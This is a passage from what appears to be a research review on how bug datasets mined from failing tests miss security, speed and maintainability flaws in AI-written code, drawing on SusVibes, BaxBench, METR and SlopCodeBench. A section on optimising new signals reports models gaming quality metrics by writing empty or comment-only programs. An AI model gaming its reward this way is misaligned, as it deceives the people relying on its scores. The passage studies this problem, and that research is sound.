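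Ye and colleagues discarded every altered program that compiled and passed its tests, and do not report how many there were. They reasoned that some of these changes would be harmless. Some surely were, but others were probably bugs that the tests missed, since Du and colleagues found that many errors persist to the end of a test without making any assertion fail.

Some datasets apply a second filter. *Active-SWE* (2026) starts from bug fixes in 87 popular projects and has several annotators vote on a category for each one. Six categories cover major kinds of bug, and a seventh holds everything else. The pipeline discards the seventh category, which removes changes that contained no discoverable bug but could also remove unusual bugs outside the six categories.

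### Mining the unintended bugs of a coding agent

The BugPilot pipeline of Sonwane and colleagues is the clearest case of mining bugs that a model wrote unintentionally. In their FeatAdd method, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, had to think of a new feature for each of 128 Python projects and add it through related changes in at least two files.

A feature became an entry only when a test failed, and the agent had to keep going until that happened. The dataset therefore excluded slow or insecure versions that passed every test.

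The paper's statistics cover 785 FeatAdd bugs from 86 projects. These bugs are larger than those in other datasets and spread across more files. The average change that introduced one was 4,376 tokens long and touched 4.2 files, compared with 394 tokens and 1.2 files in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that engineers checked by hand. The token counts overstate the difference somewhat, because about half of the lines in the FeatAdd changes were documentation.

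For comparison, the researchers told an agent to insert bugs on purpose. Most of those bugs involved stale stored data or two parts of a program accidentally changing the same object. The instructions had suggested almost exactly these kinds of mistake, so the lack of variety is not surprising. FeatAdd's bugs were spread more evenly across types, which is an advantage of collecting unplanned mistakes.

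They were also harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of them, compared with 54.6% of the deliberate bugs and about 65% of the bugs in two earlier datasets, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. Some of this difficulty may come from faulty tests, since the audit of SWE-Gym found that tasks no model could solve often had tests that rejected correct repairs.

### What the mined bugs are good for

The main argument for this kind of data is that training on it works. Sonwane and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-32B on about 5,600 records of Claude repairing bugs from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. The trained model solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. They then added 1,200 records from one source at a time and averaged the results over three runs.

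| Additional training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Deliberately inserted bugs | 49.9% |
| More SWE-smith bugs | 50.5% |
| More R2E-Gym bugs | 50.7% |
| FeatAdd bugs | 51.9% |

FeatAdd did best, but its lead over R2E-Gym was only about six of the 500 tasks. Reinforcement learning on the FeatAdd bugs reached 52.4%, and training once on a larger mixture of all three sources reached 54.6%. Results for a 14-billion-parameter model were less consistent. Adding the FeatAdd records lowered its score from 41.1% to 40.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 42.2% and the larger mixture raised it to 45.3%.

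Training on bugs mined by running code can make a model better at repairing code, at least as measured by tests. But SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure whether a model notices a slow method or a security hole in code that passes its tests. Gains on this benchmark therefore give no direct evidence about the third link, that critics inherit the datasets' bias toward failures that tests detect.

### Ten categories and what they leave out

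To compare the kinds of bug in different datasets, Sonwane and colleagues pooled the bugs and had a language model summarise them, group the summaries and summarise again. This produced ten categories:

- changes to an interface that break the code calling it
- errors of logic
- mishandled inputs and boundary values
- arguments passed on incorrectly between classes
- missing names or imports
- stale or inconsistent stored data
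- accidental sharing or alteration of objects
- violations of an external standard
- mishandled files and other resources
- leaks of credentials or other sensitive data

Only the last category concerns security, and it is fairly narrow. No category covers slowness or poor structure. In one example, though, a change to typeguard, a library that checks the types of values in a running program, wasted memory by keeping objects after the program had finished with them. The project had a test for this, so the leak became an observable failure. Mining can capture waste when developers write tests for it.

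The dataset may contain slow programs even though it has no performance category. The model had to assign each bug to one of ten lettered categories, with no option for "other", so it would have filed a slow program under a different heading. The repeated summarising could also have dropped a rare kind of flaw.

Sonwane and colleagues argue that FeatAdd's bugs are natural because their mix of categories resembles that of R2E-Gym and SWE-bench, which come from changes that people made. This resemblance is good evidence that FeatAdd's bugs are more realistic than bugs inserted on purpose. However, every entry in R2E-Gym and SWE-bench also had to fail a test. If all three datasets passed through the same filter, they could closely resemble each other and still differ from the full range of flaws that people and models produce.

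The researchers warn that their method may become less effective over time. If the model that adds features stops breaking tests, it will stop supplying bugs. They suggest using the weaker model being trained to write the faulty code instead.

That would maintain the supply of bugs for training a repair agent. It is less helpful for a critic that has to check the stronger model, because the stronger model may no longer make the weaker model's mistakes. Telling the stronger model to continue until a test fails has a similar problem. As the model improves, its bugs will depend on that instruction more often and will be less like the mistakes it makes in ordinary work.

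### Improvements recorded as bugs

Correct code can also enter a dataset because it fails a test. One of Sonwane and colleagues' example bugs comes from Pygments, a syntax-highlighting library. One of the library's tests compares the contrast of each colour scheme with a stored value. An agent's change improved the contrast, and the test failed with a message that began "congrats, you improved a contrast!" and included instructions to run a script that updates the stored values.

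The pipeline recorded this as a bug. A language model then wrote the usual bug report from the test's output, even noting that such improvements should normally be welcome. The entry is also oddly categorized as an example of accidentally sharing or altering objects.

Two more of the printed examples look doubtful. One involves Faker, a library that generates fake names, addresses and other data using generators called providers. A test compared the available providers with a fixed list and failed because there was an extra one for technology. That provider was evidently the feature the agent had added, so the resulting report describes the feature itself as a bug. The other example involves tldextract, a library that splits up web addresses. Examples in its documentation failed an automatic check, but according to the report, the code seemed to work, since all the ordinary tests passed.

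That makes three of the nine examples, but they were chosen to illustrate categories, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole dataset. The Faker entry is also arguably defensible, because a careful developer would have updated the fixed list along with the code.

Such entries give a repair agent some wasted or misleading practice. For example, an agent could "fix" the Pygments case by making the colours harder to read. A critic trained on the same entry is taught to object to an improvement, which would tend to raise its false-positive rate. The same filter can therefore make a critic too lenient about flaws that tests miss and too harsh about changes that tests were not written to expect.

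Ambiguous instructions can produce the same error. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) found in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* that some programs failed because the problem description was incomplete and the model had guessed the missing details differently from the test's author. This affected 0.8% of the problems in the hardest of their three benchmarks. They gave these cases their own label, which an automatic pipeline usually would not do.

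### Whether hand-made taxonomies escape the filter

Several research teams have read model-written code and sorted its bugs by hand. The two largest efforts described here started from programs that failed, so their lists are a weaker check on the mined datasets than lists from a random sample of programs would be.

Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, studied Python functions written by three early models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. They randomly drew 333 of the 1,997 samples that an existing benchmark had flagged for failing a test or stopping with an error. Two researchers labelled each sample independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. They worked without a fixed list of labels and arrived at ten patterns after about 108 hours.

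The most common bug pattern was misinterpreting the request, followed by missing a corner case (an unusual input that needs special treatment). Others included using an object that does not exist and doing something nobody asked for, such as when Codex had to return a list of command-line options and also sorted it.

One of the ten patterns, "silly mistake", includes redundant conditions and unnecessary conversions. Tambon and colleagues give an example in which both branches of a condition contain the same statement. They note that such code may not cause a bug by itself, so it is close to a maintainability flaw. Human readers evidently notice poor structure when they look for it, but here they examined only programs that had already failed, so the study can't show how common poor structure is in programs that passed.

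The mix of bugs also varied by model. Missed corner cases made up 5.6% of the labels for CodeGen, 19.9% for PanGu-Coder and 23.5% for Codex, which Tambon and colleagues considered the strongest of the three. Three old models are too few to establish a trend, but if it held for newer models, a larger share of their remaining bugs would involve unusual inputs, which ordinary tests are less likely to try.

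Tambon and colleagues checked their list by surveying 34 practitioners and researchers, who reported meeting the ten patterns in roughly the same proportions as in the list. The survey supports those proportions but is a weaker test of whether the list is complete, because the questions described only the ten patterns and respondents could mention anything else only in optional comment boxes.

Dou and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale, collecting 5,072 bugs from seven models. A script first sorted the bugs by the Python interpreter's output, labeling them syntax bugs if the code could not be parsed, runtime bugs if it stopped with an error, and functional bugs if it gave a wrong answer. Twenty-two experts then divided these into 12 subtypes, and the two stages took 2,400 hours. Dou and colleagues describe the three main types as covering all possible bugs, which is true only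 if every bug shows up in the interpreter's output.

None of the 12 bug subtypes covers security or maintainability. Dou and colleagues argue that short, simple code is easier to maintain, but they measured length and complexity separately from bugs. They found that correct model-written programs tended to have fewer lines than the reference solutions but slightly more complex logic.

Their taxonomy covers slow code mainly through time limits. In their example, a model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two, by calling itself twice at every step. The function gives correct answers, but it needs 177 calls for the tenth number and more than 331 million for the fortieth. A benchmark that tested only the tenth number would record the program as correct, while one that tested the fortieth with a time limit would probably record a bug.

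Each program also received only one label, for its first error, and a functional bug counted only if the program had no syntax or runtime bug. This method is a sensible way to find root causes, but it omits any other flaws in the same program.

Some taxonomies start from something other than a failure. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (2026) describes an earlier taxonomy of inefficient Python written by language models, whose creators started from a language model's judgements. Studies that use automatic code checkers also find other kinds of flaw. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) applied one to 1,210 changes by coding agents that projects had already accepted, and its categories include poor structure and possible security weaknesses. The contents of a taxonomy seem to depend a good deal on how its creators chose the code they read.

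### Why the entries cannot reveal what is missing

An audit can count and sort a dataset's entries and find some that don't belong, but it can't measure the capture probability. If FeatAdd contains no slow programs, the agent may have written none, or it may have written hundreds that passed their tests.

Comparing datasets helps a little, as the counts from the survey do, but every dataset has its own filter. For example, *PROBE* (2026) contains 2,457 bugs from 20 projects, and these did not have to fail a test. For each project, the researchers chose a past date, examined every change up to a later date and kept the repaired bugs that had already been present on the first date. They used a language model to decide whether each change corrected the program's behaviour, which excluded repairs that only improved its structure. The dataset also omits bugs that nobody had repaired by the later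 date, as the researchers acknowledge.

When coding agents searched the same projects for bugs, their findings matched one another but not the bugs that maintainers had fixed. The agents may have found real bugs that the maintainers had missed or considered unimportant, or they may have reported the same false alarms. The list of fixes isn't enough to tell which, because it may omit real bugs that nobody had fixed yet.

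## Security and speed tests on code that already passes

To measure what a mining pipeline leaves out, researchers have to re-examine programs that passed their tests, using a different oracle. Several teams have done this for security. They ask a model to write software, run functional tests to check that it does what was requested, and then attack the programs that pass. The share they can break shows how often serious flaws occur in code that a pipeline would discard or label correct.

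### Security holes in working code

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, the benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, from vulnerabilities that developers of open-source Python projects had introduced and later repaired. For each of 186 tasks, they took the project as it was just before the repair and had an agent delete the feature that contained the vulnerability. Another agent, told not to mention security, wrote a request for the missing feature. The agent under test then had to rebuild it. The projects averaged 236,000 lines.

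The tasks average 66.9 functional tests, which come from the version before the repair, and 3.5 security tests, which mostly come from the repair. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original, vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. A mining pipeline that ran only the functional tests would therefore have labelled all 186 original human implementations correct.

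The table gives results for four models using SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit a project's files and run its code. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 65% |

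Zhao and colleagues also ran the four models through two other agent programs. Across all 12 combinations, between 59% and 86% of the working solutions were insecure.

For Claude 4 Sonnet, these percentages correspond to 106 working solutions, of which 22 were secure. A pipeline that labelled code by its functional tests would label all 106 as sound, including the 84 insecure ones. A critic trained on those labels would be rewarded for approving an insecure program nearly four times as often as for approving a secure one, which is how trained silence arises.

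This ratio does not apply to code in general, because every SusVibes task concerns a feature that a human developer had already got wrong, and much ordinary code has no security role. The benchmark covers cases where a security mistake is easy to make, which is also where a critic would be most useful.

The mistakes are easy to miss. In one task, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro rebuilt the part of a web library that restores a user's login session from a cookie. The code stored the session's maximum age and read its creation time, but never used them to check whether the session had expired. A test that logs in and reads the session a second later would pass, even though an attacker could get in with a cookie stolen months earlier.

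In another task, Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. When an account had no usable password, its version returned immediately. The secure version first does a dummy calculation, so that every check takes about the same time. Without that delay, an attacker can use the response times to work out which usernames exist.

Like the leak through the "access denied" and "no such file" messages, this flaw can be seen only by comparing replies, but Django's developers wrote a test for it. The test's name, test_make_password_calls, suggests that it checks for the slow calculation rather than timing the reply. If so, the developers replaced a requirement about many runs with a stricter one that a single run can violate.

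In the runs behind the main results, agents made these mistakes even though the prompt included a general reminder to follow good security practice. When Zhao and colleagues also named the exact type of weakness to avoid, Claude 4 Sonnet's share of solutions that were both working and secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and its share of working solutions, secure or not, fell slightly.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) starts from descriptions of 28 server programs, such as a message board and a store for credit card numbers, rather than from past mistakes. It requests each program in 14 programming frameworks, which gives 392 tasks. Security experts wrote the attacks, which cover an average of 3.3 types of weakness per program. Some attacks send malicious requests, and others search the server's database for passwords stored without proper protection.

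Of the 11 models tested, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 60%. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of programs that were both working and secure, at 35%. Attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

One of the 28 programs is a calculator that receives a sum as text and returns the answer. The easiest way to write it is to pass the text to the programming language's interpreter. That gives the right answer to every sum, but it also runs any code an attacker sends instead.

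BaxBench is probably closer to ordinary work than SusVibes, but Vero and colleagues also selected programs with potential vulnerabilities, so neither benchmark measures how common security holes are across all model-written code. Both do show that passing functional tests is weak evidence of security in code that strangers can attack.

### Results for the models of October 2026

The models in those two studies are now old. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code and tested 13 models that were current in October 2026. On BaxBench, the three closed models produced working and secure programs in 56% to 59% of single attempts, compared with a best result of 35% in early 2025.

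Progress on SusVibes is less clear. For every frontier model Kadam tested, closed or open, the pass rate on functional tests was 38 to 44 percentage points higher than on security tests. This means each agent wrote working but insecure code on 71 to 83 of the 186 tasks, or about four in ten. Claude 4 Sonnet's gap in the original study was 45 points.

The share of working code that is insecure can fall even if the gap stays nearly constant. If an agent got 80% of the features working and had a gap of 41 points, about half of its working code would be insecure, compared with four-fifths for Claude 4 Sonnet. Kadam found that models with better scores on a separate test of programming ability produced more solutions on SusVibes that both worked and were secure, with a correlation of 0.97.

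Across the 13 models, security and maintainability both rose with capability. The correlation between success on recent programming contests and the BaxBench score was 0.97. Part of this correlation is built in, because BaxBench counts a program as secure only if it works. But contest success also had a correlation of −0.97 with the number of security warnings per thousand lines from an automatic code checker, a measure that does not depend on whether the program works. Stronger models therefore seem to write safer code, at least with respect to the weaknesses that checkers detect.

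This weakens the second link of the argument somewhat, since it suggests that the excluded flaws become rarer as models improve. But functional bugs become rarer too, and how misleading a passing test is depends on the relative frequency of the two. Kadam cites a 2026 benchmark with 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The six agents tested wrote working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. These figures imply that between 66% and 73% of that agent's working solutions were insecure, depending on how many tasks it got working.

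### Slow code and unreliable timings

The evidence about speed is older and weaker. On EffiBench, a 2024 benchmark of short programming problems, GPT-4's solutions took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human-written reference solutions. A program that takes three times as long would pass most tests, since few have a time limit that strict.

Among later models, Kadam found almost no relation between a model's capability and the speed of its code on short problems. Contest success had a correlation of 0.22 with a score based on processor instruction counts and 0.15 with one based on running time. On a third benchmark, which compares running times with those of expert solutions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48%, while three less capable open models scored between 57% and 62%.

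*GSO* (2025) tests whether an agent can make code in a whole project faster without breaking it. The agent gets a snapshot of a real codebase and performance tests that measure running time and correctness. Its target is the speed that a human developer reached with an actual change to that project. Leading agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of the 102 tasks in 2025. On *SWE-fficiency*, a similar benchmark with 498 tasks, agents achieved on average less than 23% of the experts' speedup.

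Those scores are out of date. In Kadam's tests, results on GSO and SWE-fficiency correlated strongly with success on a separate set of long programming tasks (0.95 and 0.98, respectively). So the finding that efficiency does not improve with capability applies only to short problems.

One possible explanation is that strong models can speed up code but don't try unless asked. The task in GSO is to make code faster, while the tests on short problems mostly require a correct answer and then time it. But when Kadam added a general instruction to write good code, including efficient code, no model's efficiency improved by more than the margin of error.

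The tests may also be too easy. Kadam describes a study that took 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks, including EffiBench, and ran each one 30 times. Only 6.11% of the solutions the benchmarks supply as fast were significantly faster than the standard solution on the tests provided. If the inputs are too small to separate a fast method from an ordinary one, even tests designed to detect slowness can miss most of it, and they can't show whether newer models choose faster methods.

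Timings are also noisy. In one study that Kadam cites, running time varied by 12% from run to run, while the count of processor instructions varied by 0.03%. Benchmarks built from whole projects have the same problem on a larger scale. When researchers replayed the official human improvements on four types of machine, only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks met the benchmark's own validity rules every time, compared with 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498.

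These studies show that code that passes its tests can be needlessly slow, but they don't reliably estimate how often this happens or measure how much it matters. A function that takes three times as long as necessary may go unnoticed if it runs once a day, but could waste a lot of computing time if it runs a million times an hour.

### The objection that attacks and timings are runs too

Security and speed tests also work by running the program. Every insecure solution in SusVibes produced an observable failure when someone ran the right test. One could therefore object that the bias comes entirely from running too narrow a set of tests, not from collecting bugs by running code.

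Running code can reveal many security and performance flaws if the tests check for them. If a pipeline had run the SusVibes security tests as well as the functional ones, it would have captured all 84 of Claude 4 Sonnet's working but insecure solutions instead of none, with no other change in method. The first link of the argument therefore depends on which tests pipelines actually use, and these are usually the ones a project already has.

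Running code can even be a better way to find security holes than static analysis, the main automatic alternative, in which a program inspects code without running it. Kadam cites a study in which CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, detected only 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code. A successful attack proves that a hole exists. Vero and colleagues chose attacks over static analysis partly because analysers miss real holes and report false ones.

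But good security tests are hard to build. Zhao and colleagues started with about 20,000 records of repaired vulnerabilities, of which about 2,000 were in Python projects. Only about 450 of those used a recent enough version of Python and included changes to the tests. Problems building and running the tasks cut the number to 200, and a final human check left 186. Most of the initial loss came from the choice of language, so the overall ratio exaggerates the difficulty. Still, more than three-quarters of the Python records dropped out at the next step, partly because many repairs came without tests.

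Five software engineers examined the developers' existing security tests and found that 6.5% were tied to the details of the original repair instead of the security property. Another 44.0% checked the right property but might have rejected some unusual secure solutions. The engineers revised the tests they could. A pipeline that used the developers' tests unchanged would have added some secure programs to the dataset as bugs.

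BaxBench reduces the work of writing attacks by reusing them. The attacks depend only on the requests a server accepts, so one set works for all 14 versions of a program, whatever language they are in, and 28 sets cover 392 tasks. Attacks can't be reused this way when agents change arbitrary projects, because projects differ in their interfaces and in what an attacker should not be able to do.

Somebody has to think of an attack before a test can check for it, which is a bigger problem than cost. Most of the SusVibes security tests exist because someone had already found and fixed the vulnerability. The average task covers 1.08 types of weakness, so Claude 4 Sonnet's 22 "secure" solutions could have other, untested vulnerabilities. Vero and colleagues likewise describe their results as an upper bound on security, and note that running a program may leave some paths through it unexplored.

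Speed tests have the same limit, since somebody has to think to try the slow "/safedir" guard on a large directory. No attack or workload would reveal that the correct check had been pasted into ten functions.

Research on these flaws also seems to favor what is convenient to run. In *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 studies that looked beyond whether generated code works. Security received 33.6% of the attention, efficiency 23.3% and maintainability 17.2%. Practitioners at two industry workshops instead put maintainability and readability first. Sun and colleagues suggest that the ease of running Python has also shaped the evidence, since Python is the most studied language for every quality they considered.

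Better tests can add many security and performance flaws to a mined dataset, but the sample will still be biased toward flaws that somebody knew how to test for.

### What happens when models optimise the new signal

Another problem arises if the model that writes the code also learns from the new tests. Kadam's review found that optimising any single automatic measure of quality invites gaming, in which a model raises its score without improving the code. In one of the studies, a model trained only to score well on quality learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. In another, almost empty output received a perfect maintainability score. In a third, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks.

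Kadam's own experiments show a milder version of this. In one technique, the model revised its program after seeing the findings of automatic code checkers. Claude Opus 5.5 used up to four calls per task, and a revision counted only if it still passed the public tests. The share of its programs with at least one reported security issue fell from 42.7% to 13.8%. On BaxBench, which tests security by actually attacking the programs, the share that were both working and secure rose only from 58.5% to 61.5%, a change within the margin of error.

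Kadam compared the technique with writing several programs and keeping the one that ranked best. For all four models in the experiment, a language model acting as judge gave lower ratings for overall quality to the programs revised with the checkers' findings. Human raters also tended to rate the revised programs lower, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

This does not clearly prove gaming, because the models may have actually fixed what the checkers reported, and those reports may have had little to do with whether an attack would succeed. The practical result is similar either way. Kadam also compared the same method, keeping the best of several programs, with 29 published techniques for making code more secure. On one open model, 23 of the techniques reduced the number of warnings from an automatic detector, but only 6 increased the share of programs that both worked and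 were secure. Most of the individual differences were small enough to be due to chance, but chance does not easily explain the gap between 23 and 6.

Adding tests to a mining pipeline does not solve this problem. Like ordinary tests, a fixed set of attacks stops capturing flaws once the model can revise its code against it, and the team could easily mistake this for the model becoming safe. Kadam recommends measuring quality with a different instrument from the one that guides the model. For mining, this means keeping some attacks hidden from the model and replacing them once it has trained on code whose flaws they exposed.

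## What human reviewers object to in code that passes its tests

Someone reading the code would notice ten pasted copies of the "/safedir" check almost at once, but no test, attack or timing measurement exposes the duplication. Code review records therefore give some idea of what a pipeline misses when it collects flaws by running code. These records are also incomplete, because reviewers miss some flaws too.

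### Reviews of code that people wrote

*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classifies 388 defects from nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software and 371 from 23 reviews by students in a course. Mäntylä and Lassenius observed the company reviews and collected the defect logs from the student reviews. In both settings the programmers had tested the code before the review, informally at the company and with automated tests in the course.

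One study of code reviews at a company and among students classed a defect as functional if it could make the program fail when it ran, and as an evolvability defect if it made the code harder to understand or change, more prone to error or less compliant with standards. About 75% of the reviewers' findings were evolvability defects. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students.

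Only about 10% of the evolvability defects concerned layout, such as indentation and blank lines. At the company, 55% concerned structure and about a third concerned documentation, a category that included uninformative names. The structural defects included code that never ran, functions in the wrong module, and separate pieces of code that did the same job in different ways.

Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, studied what developers changed after a review, since they ignore some comments. Of more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, they found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the movement of molecules. Across more than 1,400 changes, the share that affected only maintainability was 81% in a random ConQAT sample, 75% in a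 recent ConQAT sample and 69% in the GROMACS sample. People who build code-quality tools may be unusually strict about quality, but that would not explain the GROMACS figure.

The proportions were less lopsided at Microsoft. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, sorted 570 comments from 200 discussions there. Comments on improving readability, coding practice and removing unused code made up 29%, and comments on defects made up 14%. Only five comments concerned security. Yet 44% of the 873 programmers they surveyed gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code.

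Testing had already removed some of the functional bugs, and reviewers find some flaws more easily than others, so maintainability flaws may not make up three-quarters of the flaws in tested code. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees complained that some colleagues looked for formatting mistakes because these are easy to find. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems. A reviewer, like a test suite, has a capture probability for each kind of flaw, perhaps high for a bad variable name and low for a missing permission check. A critic trained only on review comments could avoid the tests' bias but learn the reviewers' bias.

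Newer studies also report a different mix. In *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), 44.4% of the human comments that called for action concerned correctness and reliability, 19.2% quality and maintainability, and 19.1% security. Of the 19,007 comments on pull requests written by coding agents in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), 38.5% concerned functional correctness, logic or new features, 10.3% style, and 2.9% security.

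These categories do not match the older ones, so the figures can't show that reviewers' priorities have changed. The second study, for example, puts feature requests and bug reports in the same category. But these results are still a good reason not to apply the 75% figure to model-written code.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail the review

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with human judgement more directly. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts.

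METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and judged none ready to merge. Only four had passed the tests, and one of those still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type problems, and two had other faults such as verbose or brittle code. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each.

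Verbose, brittle or similarly poor code appeared in 7 of the 11 submissions that failed the tests and 2 of the 4 that passed. Four is far too few to establish a rate, but similar proportions would be expected if test results are almost unrelated to maintainability. A mining pipeline would have collected the seven poorly written programs that failed, but it would have described only their test failures.

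The larger study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four active maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the main analysis used the patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

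Maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the patches that had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

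The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as a good patch from a person. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and this would have raised the human acceptance rate. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

The main reason for each rejection was that the patch didn't fix the reported problem, broke other code, or worked but was badly written or ignored the project's standards. Only rejections for the last reason are evidence about maintainability. The others were for ordinary bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, and better tests could have caught many of them.

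The mix of these reasons varied by model, and models that passed more tests did not reliably write code that was better in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4's patches were hardly more acceptable overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, because many that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

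METR does not present the results as a limit on what models can do. All five models are now old, and the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. But a mining pipeline also evaluates code before any reviewer has asked for changes.

### Code that agents extend repeatedly

A patch is a small addition to a project that people designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents have to extend their own designs, using 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic fixes. An agent that designed the first version around Python alone has to rework it. At every stage, the agent sees only the new requirements and the code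 it wrote in earlier stages.

Their measure of structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They first give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Here CC is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function, and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and ten 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 10 each, so erosion is 200/300, or about 0.67. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

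Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches that one shared helper could have replaced. Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion and verbosity in 473 open-source Python projects and samples of their past versions.

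| Measure | Agents' code | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

A step is one stage for the agents and one sampled change for the projects. A stage and a sampled change may differ a lot in size, so the growth rates are hard to compare. The averages are more informative, although they compare new programs with established projects.

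Even the best agent, running GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages, so the results describe model-written code in general more than code that passes its tests. But the two quality measures don't depend on test results, and a test suite would not have detected the growth of that main function.

Telling the agents to avoid a list of bad habits improved code quality considerably. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the open-source projects, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases quality still declined from one stage to the next. This supports METR's view that better instructions could fix some quality problems, but it also suggests that such instructions could lower the pass rate.

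It is less clear that such measures identify the code that is hardest to build on. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had agents make a second change on top of a first change by either a person or an agent. It compared the tasks that agents solved only on top of human code with those they solved only on top of agent code. Most standard measures of maintainability looked similar in the two groups. One difference was whether the first agent had altered how the program handled bad input and errors. For example, an agent might return an empty value where the human version would raise an error.

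Sun and colleagues held workshops with 15 participants from seven organisations. The practitioners who put maintainability first worried more about large programs than about small pieces of code. One company was concerned about large codebases with parts 10 to 15 years old, and another had found that models wrote acceptable small fragments but that larger systems were hard to read and maintain. This evidence is fairly weak, since three participants had co-written the study and each session opened with a presentation of its literature review. Some participants suspected that people expect more of generated code than of code written by colleagues.

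### Taste and the risk of nitpicking

Some of these complaints are surely matters of taste. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. The adjusted gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them could reflect one reviewer's strictness as much as the quality of the patches. In GROMACS, authors and reviewers agreed to drop 35% of review comments without making a change.

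Beller and colleagues studied 973 tasks from ConQAT and found that the identity of the reviewer had no significant effect on the number of changes, although one would expect an effect if taste explained most of the objections. More than 90% of ConQAT's review comments led to a change. The developers attributed the consistency to having worked together for years. So a team can share a standard, but that standard might be local, and a critic trained on ConQAT's reviews could apply the team's habits to everyone else's code.

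In METR's study, maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable, which allows a better test. The human patches averaged about 90%, so many of the rejected ones must have failed over small matters. When METR counted any patch above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores. This lower bar should have closed much of the gap if maintainers had mostly rejected the models' patches over small matters too, so such objections do not explain most of the difference. Some of the remaining difference is due to wrong behaviour rather than poor quality.

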